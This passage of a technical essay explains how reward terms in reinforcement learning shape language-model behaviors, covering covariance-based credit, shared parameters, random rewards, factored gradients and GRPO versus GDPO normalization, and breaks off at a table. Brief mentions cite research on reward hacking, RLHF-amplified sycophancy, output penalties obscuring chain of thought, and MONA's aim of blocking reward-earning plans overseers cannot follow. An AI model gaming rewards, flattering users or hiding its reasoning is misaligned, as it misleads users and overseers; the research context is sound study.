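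The sign flips at $w = 0.6$, which equals the gap in accuracy between responses with the habit (80 percent correct) and those without it (20 percent correct). They are equal because the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the habit's benefit and its penalty, so it cancels. A penalty therefore reduces a habit only if it exceeds the gap in average reward from all the other terms. If a habit is equally common among successes and failures, a tiny penalty is enough to reduce it.

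A weaker penalty of $w = 0.5$ still cuts the habit's initial growth from 0.15 to 0.025. Because the covariances change as the policy changes, the habit may start to decline later in training.

### Association, causation and noise

The formula does not depend on why the habit and correct answers occur together. Restating the question might help the model solve it, or the model might have learned both restating and solving from the same well-written textbooks, in which case removing the restatement would leave the answers just as good. Both cases have the same covariance and, under the formula's assumptions, the same first update. The association is also specific to the current policy, so the same habit may accompany success in one model and failure in another.

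A behavior that is independent of a reward term gets no credit from it in expectation. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) constructs such a case with pairs of copies of a model. One copy's rewards depend on its own answers, and its twin receives the same rewards whatever the twin answers. Both copies also lose 0.2 reward for giving one particular first answer. The twin can still learn from this penalty, the only part of its total reward that depends on its answers. The two copies' answers diverged during training.

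In a finite sample, however, independent quantities rarely have a covariance of exactly zero. If half of 16 responses are rewarded and, independently, half have some habit, the sample covariance is typically about 0.06 above or below zero, which is a large error compared with the 0.15 in the example. Averaging over 64 prompts reduces the error to less than 0.01.

In *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022) work out how noise affects a natural policy gradient with two actions. If $x$ is the probability of the first action and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average rewards, the expected change per step is $\alpha x(1-x)(r_1 - r_2)$ plus a correction of order $\alpha^2$. They identify the first term with natural selection and the random fluctuations around it with genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequencies in a finite population. Even a useless behavior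 can therefore become common by luck, though a low learning rate makes this less likely because it reduces the variance of the noise faster than it reduces selection.

### Neural networks and shared parameters

A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, and developers usually train it with variants of the ordinary gradient. The behavior's average is still a function of the parameters, $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f]$. When the parameters move along the gradient of the total reward, it changes at the rate

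$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \nabla_\theta F \cdot \sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta J_k = \sum_k w_k\left(\nabla_\theta F \cdot \nabla_\theta J_k\right)$$

An inner product of two gradients replaces each covariance. It is positive if the direction that most increases the behavior also increases reward term $k$. The sum still has one part for each term.

To see what is inside the inner product, we can write both gradients as averages over samples. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that the policy gradient on a prompt is the covariance of the reward with the score vector. The gradient of $F$ has the same form, with $f$ in place of the reward. Combining them gives

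$$\nabla_\theta F \cdot \nabla_\theta J_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x,y) - F(x)\big)\;A_k(x',y')\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\Big]$$

where $F(x)$ is the behavior's average on prompt $x$, and $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are two independent draws of a prompt and a response. The last factor is the overlap of two score vectors. It says how much the log-probability of $y$ rises when a small step makes $y'$ more likely.

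With a natural gradient and a free parameter per response, the corresponding factor effectively links each response only to itself, and the expression reduces to the covariance. In a network, the overlap also links different responses and different prompts. A behavior can therefore grow on prompts that never receive reward. It can also grow despite zero covariance with the reward, if it relies on the same parameters as something that earned reward. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that sharing across prompts both suppresses and amplifies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways the designer didn't intend.

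Even without shared parameters, the ordinary gradient does not follow the covariance formula. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares it with the replicator equation and finds an extra factor of each action's own probability, which favors actions that are already common. If two responses earn the same reward, the natural gradient preserves the ratio of their probabilities. The ordinary gradient shifts that ratio toward the more common response, as both *Wrong the Same Way* and Barzdukas and colleagues prove for simple policies.

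This changes the numbers in the habit example. If each row of the table is a single response with its own parameter, the ordinary gradient changes the habit's frequency at the rate $0.075 - 0.085w$. The habit then grows whenever the penalty $w$ is below about 0.88, instead of 0.6, because the gradient gives more weight to the two common rows.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data and found that reinforcement learning consistently converged toward one dominant output distribution and amplified patterns from pretraining. That fits a bias toward common responses, but models of different sizes trained on the same mixture converged to different distributions, so frequency in the data isn't the only influence.

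The formula is much less reliable for predicting exact changes in real training runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared measured changes in entropy with the covariances that should predict them, and found generally weak correlations. The paper suggests that the optimizer causes the mismatch, since the formula's derivation assumes plain gradient steps.

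### Why rare behaviors move slowly

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a habit that appears in half of all responses and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1 percent of them. With the same gap in reward, the rare habit becomes more frequent about 25 times more slowly under the natural gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, with one parameter controlling the habit, the factor is squared, so the rare habit grows about 640 times more slowly.

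The difference between the two gradients is even larger over a habit's whole rise from rare to common. Suppose responses with the habit always score 1 point more than those without it. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent of responses takes 4.6 units of training time under the natural gradient and 108 under the ordinary one. Starting from 0.01 percent, it takes 9.2 units and about 10,000. The natural gradient multiplies the odds of the habit by a constant factor per unit of time, so starting 100 times lower only doubles the time needed. Under the ordinary gradient, the time is roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the habit's starting frequency.

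These are expected rates, and when an algorithm learns from samples, the behavior also has to appear in them. In a group of 16 responses, a behavior with a probability of 0.5 percent per response appears at least once about 8 percent of the time. In the other groups, it has no effect on the advantages.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular movie quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. The models also differ in size, but Clay and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the starting probability by fine-tuning. Raising it led to fast learning, and lowering it to nearly zero prevented learning.

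Partial credit can avoid this problem. If the reward depends on how close a response is to the quotation, common responses that contain a few of the right words covary positively with the reward. Training makes these responses more frequent, and closer matches start to appear among them. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviors with negligible initial probability when the reward was dense and accurate enough.

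### Experiments on behaviors that accompany reward

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a reward for correct answers would change the language in which a model reasons. They used multiple-choice science questions with a label, A or B, at the top. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open-weight model, on about 2,000 examples that paired English reasoning with success on A questions and Chinese reasoning with success on B questions. When the model reasoned in English, it answered 90 percent of A questions correctly and refused 98 percent of B questions. When it reasoned in Chinese, it answered 88 percent of B questions correctly and refused 98 percent of A questions. When free to use either language, it reasoned in Chinese on about 40 percent of questions with each label.

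They then ran 200 steps of GRPO on B questions alone, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. On these questions, Chinese reasoning had a covariance of about 0.21 with the reward. The averages over three runs were:

| Questions | Chinese reasoning before | Chinese reasoning after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (trained) | 42% | 97% | 38% | 87% |
| A (not trained) | 40% | 95% | 55% | 11% |

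The result for A questions shows the effect of shared parameters. Chinese reasoning went along with refusing on those questions, so rewarding correct answers there would have made Chinese reasoning rarer. The updates on B questions still made it almost universal on the A questions.

In another version, the model began each answer with the name Alice or Bob, and each name was associated with success on one label. Training on A questions made nearly every answer start with Alice and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40 percent to zero. Training on B questions had the reverse effect.

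These experiments show that a reward can strengthen a property that the scoring program never checks. They are weaker evidence that a reward can strengthen a property that is associated with it but doesn't cause it. The language or name comes before the answer, and the fine-tuned model's answer depends on it, so in this model reasoning in Chinese does lead to more correct answers on B questions.

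OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar effect in ChatGPT. Models from GPT-5.1 onward increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI traced to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs to the same problem without those words. This is the within-prompt gap that the covariance formula requires, though the comparison doesn't show whether the reward favored the words themselves or a playful style that came with them.

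OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Shared parameters can explain such a spread within one training run. The words could also spread to later models through supervised training, since OpenAI found many examples containing them in the data it used for that training.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides data on a habit that nobody deliberately introduced. Some models write Python code while solving mathematics problems, even though they can't run it. Before reinforcement learning, this habit was correlated with correct answers in one model and with wrong answers in two others. The covariances below follow from the paper's reported frequencies and accuracies.

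| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Covariance | Code use when correct answers earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | +0.059 | Rises sharply, then gradually falls |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −0.016 | Falls |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.004 | Falls |

The sign of the covariance matches the initial direction in all three models. The later fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came as its accuracy without code improved, which narrowed the gap that had favored code. The match is only suggestive, because these figures pool all the test questions and the covariance within each question could differ. But code seems to affect accuracy directly. When Shao and colleagues made the models begin with a sentence about using Python, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell in the other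 two.

It is sometimes possible to predict from the initial policy what a longer run will amplify. If training reaches the best policy for the total reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the behavior's average changes by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(f,\,e^{R/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]}$$

where both quantities come from the reference model's responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this result and uses it to study why models trained on human preferences agree with users too readily. The exponential means that the shift no longer splits exactly into one part per reward term, except approximately when $\beta$ is large.

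*CriticHack* (2026) applies a similar reweighting to robots trained with rewards from a model that judges camera images. It used only the initial policy's attempts to predict how training would affect how often a robot picks the wrong object in a stacking task. The predictions held in all three arrangements of objects.

### Random rewards

A reward decided by a coin flip has zero covariance with every behavior. Shao and colleagues nevertheless found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. With the random rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65 percent to as much as 95.6 percent. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

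Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to PPO-style clipping, which makes the expected update nonzero even when the expected advantage is zero. When they removed clipping, performance no longer rose consistently, and runs with different random seeds got better or worse by chance, as expected from drift. Common responses do collect more of the random rewards, but Shao and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the gain, because once GRPO has subtracted the group's mean, common responses collect more of the random penalties too.

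Other researchers dispute this account, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two rival explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before, since it can reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 from the first 60 percent of each problem, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Or random rewards may harm stronger models less, because fewer of their rewarded answers are wrong. Noise alone doesn't seem enough to explain the rise in code use. In Fabbricatore and Palyulin's two-action model, the correction of order $\alpha^2$ pushes both probabilities toward one half, which would make a habit that starts at 65 percent less common.

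Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the model's own contribution by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training on more curated data had begun. They did this with responses from each checkpoint, 16 times per set. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained an average of 0.6 points of accuracy and the later one 4.5. On responses from the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Individual runs varied greatly, and in one the later model's accuracy rose from 13.5 to 80 percent.

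Both models received identical rewards for identical text, so the difference must come from how each model's parameters turn an update on one response into changes in its other responses. The effect also depended on the prompt. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Random rewards then raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. When they randomized the whole prompt, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent.

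## Limiting a reward term to the actions that can affect it

A response's score vector is a sum over its tokens, so an algorithm that multiplies it by the total reward pairs every reward term with every token. If a response has a perfect tool call but a missing tag, the lost format reward also lowers the probability of the call. The contributions of some misplaced pairs average to zero over many samples, and removing those pairs makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. Removing other pairs changes the objective, even though they look equally misplaced.

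### Credit that averages to zero

Let $s_t$ be the state, or situation, before action $a_t$ (a token, for a language model), and let $z_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the action's score vector. Suppose that, given $s_t$, reward term $k$ is independent of $a_t$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[r_k\,z_t \mid s_t\right] &= \mathbb{E}\left[r_k \mid s_t\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid s_t\right] \\
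&= \mathbb{E}\left[r_k \mid s_t\right] \cdot 0 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses independence, and the second uses the fact that the score vector averages to zero, which also justifies baselines. The result holds even without full independence, as long as the average of $r_k$ is the same whichever action the model takes.

The simplest case is a reward the agent has already received, which is fixed once $s_t$ is known. Each action therefore needs credit only for the rewards that come after it, called the reward-to-go. Each term has its own reward-to-go, and the terms can arrive at different times. In PPO training of language models, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, the score for the whole response arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty arrives token by token. The tenth token therefore gets credit for the response's score but not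 for the penalties on the first nine tokens.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version. It represents a computation as a graph in which arrows show what depends on what. To get an unbiased gradient, it is enough to multiply the score vector of each random choice by the sum of the costs reachable from it along the arrows. The baseline for a choice may depend on anything the choice doesn't influence.

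The actions that can affect a reward term include those that affect it indirectly, by influencing later actions. In a language model, every token is part of the input for all later tokens, so it can affect any score that depends on later text. It can't affect a score computed only on text that was already complete. Leaving an earlier passage's score out of the updates for later tokens therefore adds no bias, but leaving a later passage's score out of the updates for earlier tokens usually does.

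Removing a reward term from the updates to actions that can't affect it leaves the gradient unbiased, but those actions can still become more common through association with rewarded ones. For example, a phrase that tends to follow correct answers still becomes more common as correct answers become more common, even when the phrase's own tokens get no credit for correctness.

### Rewards defined on time intervals

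Some reward terms depend on a stretch of actions, such as one paragraph of a response or a few seconds of a robot's movement. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived the policy gradient for a total made of such terms. If $\alpha$ is the set of time steps on which a term depends, and $r_\alpha$ is the term's value, then

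$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{E}\Big[r_\alpha \sum_{t \,\le\, \max(\alpha)} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last step that a reward term depends on determines which actions get credit for it. A term that depends on steps 5 to 8 gives credit to steps 1 to 8 and none to later steps. Steps 1 to 4 are included because they helped create the situation in which steps 5 to 8 took place. Each action therefore gets credit for every term whose interval ends at that action or later. Liu and colleagues show that the remaining terms act as a baseline for that action.

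Liu and colleagues needed this result for tasks in which the only reward comes at the end of an episode. Their method trains a network to divide that reward into pieces spread over the episode, which gives the agent more frequent feedback. If the pieces don't add up to the true reward, the gradient is biased. Crediting every action with the difference removes the bias. They found that the method worked reasonably well with or without this correction, provided the network predicted the total reward well.

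The theorem also requires that a piece depend on nothing after its interval. This is easy to violate with text. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a preference score among the sentences of a response and then among the tokens of each sentence, so that the shares add up to the original score. But each sentence's share is calculated from the complete response, so the share's interval extends to the response's last token. Crediting the share only to its own sentence changes the expected update. Chen and colleagues prioritize stability over exact credit, and argue that dividing a noisy score too finely amplifies the noise.

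### Factored policy gradients

A robot may move its wheels, arm and head at the same moment. Every one of these actions comes before the reward, so their order in time doesn't rule anything out. Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, instead use knowledge of which actions can affect which terms. They record it in an influence matrix $K$, where $K_{ik}$ is 1 if action $i$ can affect term $k$ and 0 if it can't. The estimated update from action $i$ is then

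$$g_i = z_i \sum_k K_{ik}\,w_k\,r_k$$

The gradient estimate is unbiased if the matrix is correct and the policy samples the actions independently given the situation. Actions that the policy samples jointly must share one row of the matrix.

Suppose a model makes two independent choices, whether to write the required tags and which tool call to make, and gets each right half the time. Writing the tags earns 1 point and making the right call earns 3. Each choice has its own parameter, whose score is 0.5 when the model gets that choice right and −0.5 when it doesn't. After subtracting the averages, the tag reward contributes +0.5 or −0.5 to the advantage, and the tool-call reward contributes +1.5 or −1.5.

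| Tags | Call | Total advantage | Update to tag parameter from the total | Update to tag parameter from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +2.0 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2.0 | +1.00 | +0.25 |

The tag parameter's average update is 0.25 in both columns. With the total reward, however, half of the samples move the parameter in the wrong direction, and the variance is about 0.56. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true update would require averaging 900 samples. Removing the cross pair reduces the variance to zero, although at success rates other than one half the format term would still contribute some noise. The call parameter benefits less because the format term is small. Its average update is 0.75 in both columns, and its variance falls from about 0.06 to zero.

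Dropping cross pairs can also increase the variance. Suppose there is no baseline, and the format term gives every response 10 extra points while the correctness term gives 10 fewer. These changes cancel in the total, but not when the tag parameter receives the format term alone. The variance of that parameter's gradient estimate is about 1.6 with the total and about 27.6 with the format term alone. Subtracting each term's average avoids the problem in this example. Spooner and colleagues prove that if every term has a finite lower bound, the terms can be shifted by constants so that dropping pairs never increases the variance.

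In a test of the method, an agent had to find 1,000 hidden numbers, one for each component of its action. The agent learned faster and more consistently with factored gradients than with ordinary ones. A more elaborate baseline, which took the other components of the action into account, also improved on ordinary gradients, but ran at about 80 updates per second, compared with nearly 10,000 for the factored method.

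### When the influence structure is wrong or unknown

If the matrix omits a real influence, the update is biased. Spooner and colleagues deliberately omitted some influences in a simulated grid of nine traffic lights. They trained each light only on the delays in the streets next to it, although the cars it holds up or lets through will reach other lights later. The lights learned faster and ended up performing better than they did with a reward for the whole network. In a larger grid, adding back the terms from more distant lights made performance steadily worse. Spooner and colleagues suggest that the noise from the extra terms did more harm than the bias from omitting them, since a noisy update with a fixed learning rate keeps the policy fluctuating around the best one.

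In *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2023) estimate the matrix from data. A robot with wheels and an arm first acts at random, and a network learns to predict each reward term. If knowing one part of the action improves the prediction enough, the method links that part to the term. In simulation, the robot learned better using the resulting matrix than it did with ordinary PPO, and the trained policies also worked on a real robot. The procedure assumes that every influence shows up within a few steps, which is plausible for a collision penalty but less so for a reward that arrives only when the whole task is complete.

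### Separate scores for separate parts of a response

Several recent projects give different parts of a language model's output different scores. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions in two turns, searching Wikipedia in the first and answering in the second. The search turn gets credit for the quality of the search and for the final answer. The answer turn gets credit only for the final answer and its format, because by then the search is over. The model gave the exact answer 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent when the same rewards were merged into one total for both turns.

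This removal is unbiased in principle, but the whole improvement can't be attributed to it, because Wei and colleagues also normalize the search and answer rewards separately, which changes their effective weights. Their method also has a discount factor, which gives the search turn less than full credit for the answer if it is below 1. The method is hard to extend to long tasks because it compares several continuations from the same point at each turn. With eight samples per turn, a five-turn task would take $8^4 = 4{,}096$ complete attempts.

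*MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model for autonomous driving over several turns, goes further and gives each turn's score only to the tokens of that turn. This prevents a poor first turn from earning credit because the second went well. But a first turn also gets no credit for improving the second, so the method no longer follows the gradient of the summed scores.

*MONA* (2025) trains an agent so that no step gets credit for later rewards, and adds to each step's reward an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves future prospects. The aim is to keep the agent from learning multi-step plans that earn reward in ways the overseer doesn't understand.

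In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons, gives an answer and then states how confident it is. Ma and colleagues apply the correctness score only to the reasoning and answer. They apply a calibration score, which measures how well the stated confidence matches accuracy, only to the confidence statement. Withholding the correctness score from the confidence statement keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the answer is already complete. Withholding the calibration score from the reasoning and answer changes the objective, because that score depends on whether the answer was right.

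If the calibration score also applied to the reasoning, it could reward a model for always answering wrongly and stating zero confidence, because such a model would be perfectly calibrated. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model with separated scores was both more accurate and better calibrated. Its average accuracy was 60.8 percent, compared with 57.3 percent without the separation, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.128, compared with 0.258.

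The case for separating reasoning from tool use is weaker. In *MCPDisCo*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) score a model's reasoning for relevance and coherence and its tool calls for format and correctness, and apply each score only to the corresponding tokens. The reasoning therefore gets no direct credit for leading to the right call, which is presumably its purpose. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the two are still not independent, because the calls depend on the reasoning before them and both use the same parameters.

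The results don't show that the separation helps by itself. The original model completed 15.8 percent of 95 tasks. Training with separate scores raised this to 22.1 percent, and training without the separation raised it to 24.2 percent. The best result, 26.3 percent, came from combining separate scores with a step that removes the conflicting parts of the two gradients. The trained models differ from one another by two or four tasks, and each result comes from a single training run.

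Early text can affect a score that is computed only on later text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a penalty computed only on a model's final answer can change the reasoning before it.

A less drastic option shifts credit between tokens without taking all of it from any token. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the model over its own response twice for each reward term, once with the information used to check that term, such as a description of the required format, and once without it. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs get a larger share of the term's advantage. Every token keeps at least half of what an equal division would give it, and the average across tokens stays the same.

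The method made learning much faster when a term depended on only a few tokens. After 10 training steps on tool calling, a small model used the right format in 97 percent of test cases, compared with 4 percent with GRPO and 2 percent with GDPO, which normalizes the terms separately but gives all tokens equal credit. By the end of training, though, accuracy on tool calls was close to GDPO's.

On writing database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.15 percent with separate token weights for each of the three reward terms, compared with 71.55 percent for GDPO. Randomly shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the average to 71.03 percent, so the gain depended on which tokens received credit. Using one set of weights for all three terms gave 72.56 percent, which suggests that most of the gain came from finding important tokens and a smaller part from treating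 the terms separately.

These weights measure how much the checking information changes the model's predictions, not how much each token affects the score. They can therefore change the expected update, although they don't remove any term's credit to a token or reverse its sign. The method also needs checking information that can be written as text and changes the model's predictions. Zhai and colleagues note that a reward for response length doesn't meet this condition, so its credit has to stay evenly spread over all the tokens.

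## How normalization and clipping change each term's share

In the exact update, a reward term's advantage counts in proportion to its stated weight. In practice, GRPO divides the advantages by a standard deviation, PPO's clipping discards the contributions of some tokens, gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient, and an optimizer such as Adam rescales the gradient for each parameter. After these steps, a point of reward for formatting may affect the update much more or less than the developer intended.

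### Dividing by the standard deviation of the total

Take a group of $G$ responses to prompt $x$. Let $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k(x)$ be the group's mean and standard deviation on term $k$, and let $\sigma_R(x)$ be the standard deviation of its total rewards. GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R(x)} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_R(x)}\left(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k\right)$$

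Term $k$'s effective weight is therefore $w_k/\sigma_R(x)$. All terms have the same divisor, so the division doesn't change their relative shares on a given prompt. But the size of each term's contribution now depends on how much the other terms vary, because

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_l)$$

In the first section's group of four tool calls, the totals were 4, 1, 1 and −2. Their standard deviation is 2.45 (dividing by $G-1$, as in all the examples here), so a point of either correctness or format has an effective weight of 0.41. Suppose the developer adds a score from an unreliable judge, with a standard deviation of 5 and no correlation with the other two terms in this group. The divisor rises to $\sqrt{6+25} = 5.57$, and the effective weight of correctness and format falls by more than half, to 0.18, even if the judge's score is pure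 noise.

Terms that oppose each other have the reverse effect, because their negative covariance shrinks the divisor. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, warn that this can amplify noise into very large advantages. The advantages of the totals stay bounded because the division always gives them a standard deviation of 1, but the opposing contributions of the separate terms can grow without limit. A small leftover difference between the totals also becomes a full-sized advantage.

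Relative shares can also change when the update averages over many prompts, because each prompt has its own divisor. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that is slightly lower for longer correct answers, and points out that only length varies in a group where every answer is correct. If the four rewards in such a group are 1.000, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, GRPO's advantages are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, about as large as in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. The paper's method therefore subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

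When only one term varies in a group, normalization cancels its weight, because the weight multiplies both the numerator and the divisor. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this cancellation in language-model agents that earned a shaping reward for predicting what they would observe next. Changing the reward's weight over a tenfold range produced no trend in the size of the amplified signal, and training collapsed at every setting.

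Small divisors also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the variance of a prompt's gradient estimate under this normalization, and the bound doubles when the variance of the prompt's rewards halves, other things being equal. GRPO doesn't divide a KL penalty in the loss, so the division also changes the balance between the rewards and the penalty. With $\sigma_R = 0.1$, the rewards count ten times as much relative to the penalty as they would without the division.

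### Normalizing each term first

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues introduced at NVIDIA in January 2026, normalizes the terms separately before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

Term $k$'s effective weight is now $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, so it depends on how much that term varies in the group. GDPO then subtracts the batch mean of these sums and divides by their batch standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect, because every normalized term already averages zero in every group. The division rescales all terms on all prompts by the same factor, so it doesn't change their shares. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

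*MO-GRPO* (2025) showed that GRPO's advantage favors rewards with high variance and proposed reweighting rewards by their variances. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) also accounts for the correlation between terms.

The table compares the two methods on the four tool calls, before GDPO's batch step and with both stated weights set to 1. The standard deviation is 2.08 for correctness and 0.58 for format.

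| Response | GRPO: correctness + format | GRPO advantage | GDPO: correctness + format | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.02 + 0.20 | +1.22 | 1.20 + 0.87 | +2.07 |
| One value right, tags complete | −0.20 + 0.20 | 0 | −0.24 + 0.87 | +0.63 |
| Two values right, tags missing | 0.20 − 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 − 0.87 | −0.63 |
| Right tool only, tags missing | −1.02 − 0.20 | −1.22 | −1.20 − 0.87 | −2.07 |

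A point of format reward counts as much as a point of correctness reward under GRPO, but 3.6 times as much under GDPO. GDPO therefore breaks the tie between the two middle responses in favor of the one with the worse tool call. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer wanted equal weights to give each point equal value or each term equal influence.

GDPO limits the damage from the unreliable judge because, after normalization, the judge's score varies no more than any other term. If every group in the batch looked like this one, adding the judge's score would lower the effective weight of the other two terms by about 13 percent under GDPO, through the batch step, and by 56 percent under GRPO.

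The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail term is largest when half the responses pass, so GDPO gives a point more weight when nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and only one response has the wrong format, which is one of the correct ones. With a format weight of 0.5, that response's advantage before GRPO's division is $0.50 - 0.47 = +0.03$, so GRPO makes it slightly more likely. Its GDPO advantage is $0.97 - 1.88 = -0.91$, so GDPO makes it less likely. Here the normalization causes the kind of priority inversion that Yuan and colleagues describe.

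*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealized GDPO, a term's advantage energy (the overall size of its squared advantages in a batch) is proportional to the share of groups in which the term varies. A term that varies in one group out of ten has a tenth the energy of one that varies in every group. The paper proposes weights to compensate for this difference.

### Responses with equal totals

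Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with an example in which a group has two responses and the reward has two pass-or-fail terms. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response passed both checks instead of one. With two responses, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between the totals, so dividing by it leaves only the sign of the gap, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes. GDPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second.

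In this example, omitting GRPO's division works as well as GDPO. The advantages become ±0.5 and ±1, which are GDPO's values divided by $\sqrt 2$, because every pass-or-fail term that varies within a pair has the same standard deviation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that omitting the division separates the two cases. They also count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce with more responses or more terms, and GDPO produces many more.

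Liu and colleagues mistakenly state that GDPO would give nonzero advantages in their example with three responses. The first term gives scores of (1, 1, 0) and the second (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are zero too, because the normalized scores, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly. The same happens whenever two equally weighted terms add up to a constant, since one term's deviations from its mean are the negatives of the other's. With unequal weights the normalized scores wouldn't cancel, but the totals would also differ, so GRPO would distinguish the responses too.

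Three reward terms are enough for GDPO to assign different advantages when every response in the group has the same total. Suppose four responses score (1, 1, 0, 0) on the first term, (0, 0, 1, 0) on the second and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the third. Every total is 1, but GDPO's advantages are −0.13, −0.13, +0.13 and +0.13. The last two responses get higher advantages because each passed a check that all the others failed.

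*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project to train models that describe images, states the general result that if the other responses in the group stay fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on the sum of its scores. Ye and colleagues regard this as a loss of useful detail, but it follows from optimizing a sum, because the weights specify which combinations of scores are equally good. GDPO can distinguish these combinations because it follows a different objective, with weights that change with the prompt and the current policy. Having more distinct advantages doesn't by itself make that objective better, so the case for GDPO depends on how well it works in practice.

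### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues compared the methods using the format and correctness rewards of Qian and colleagues. They trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. The results for trained models are averages over five runs.

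| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
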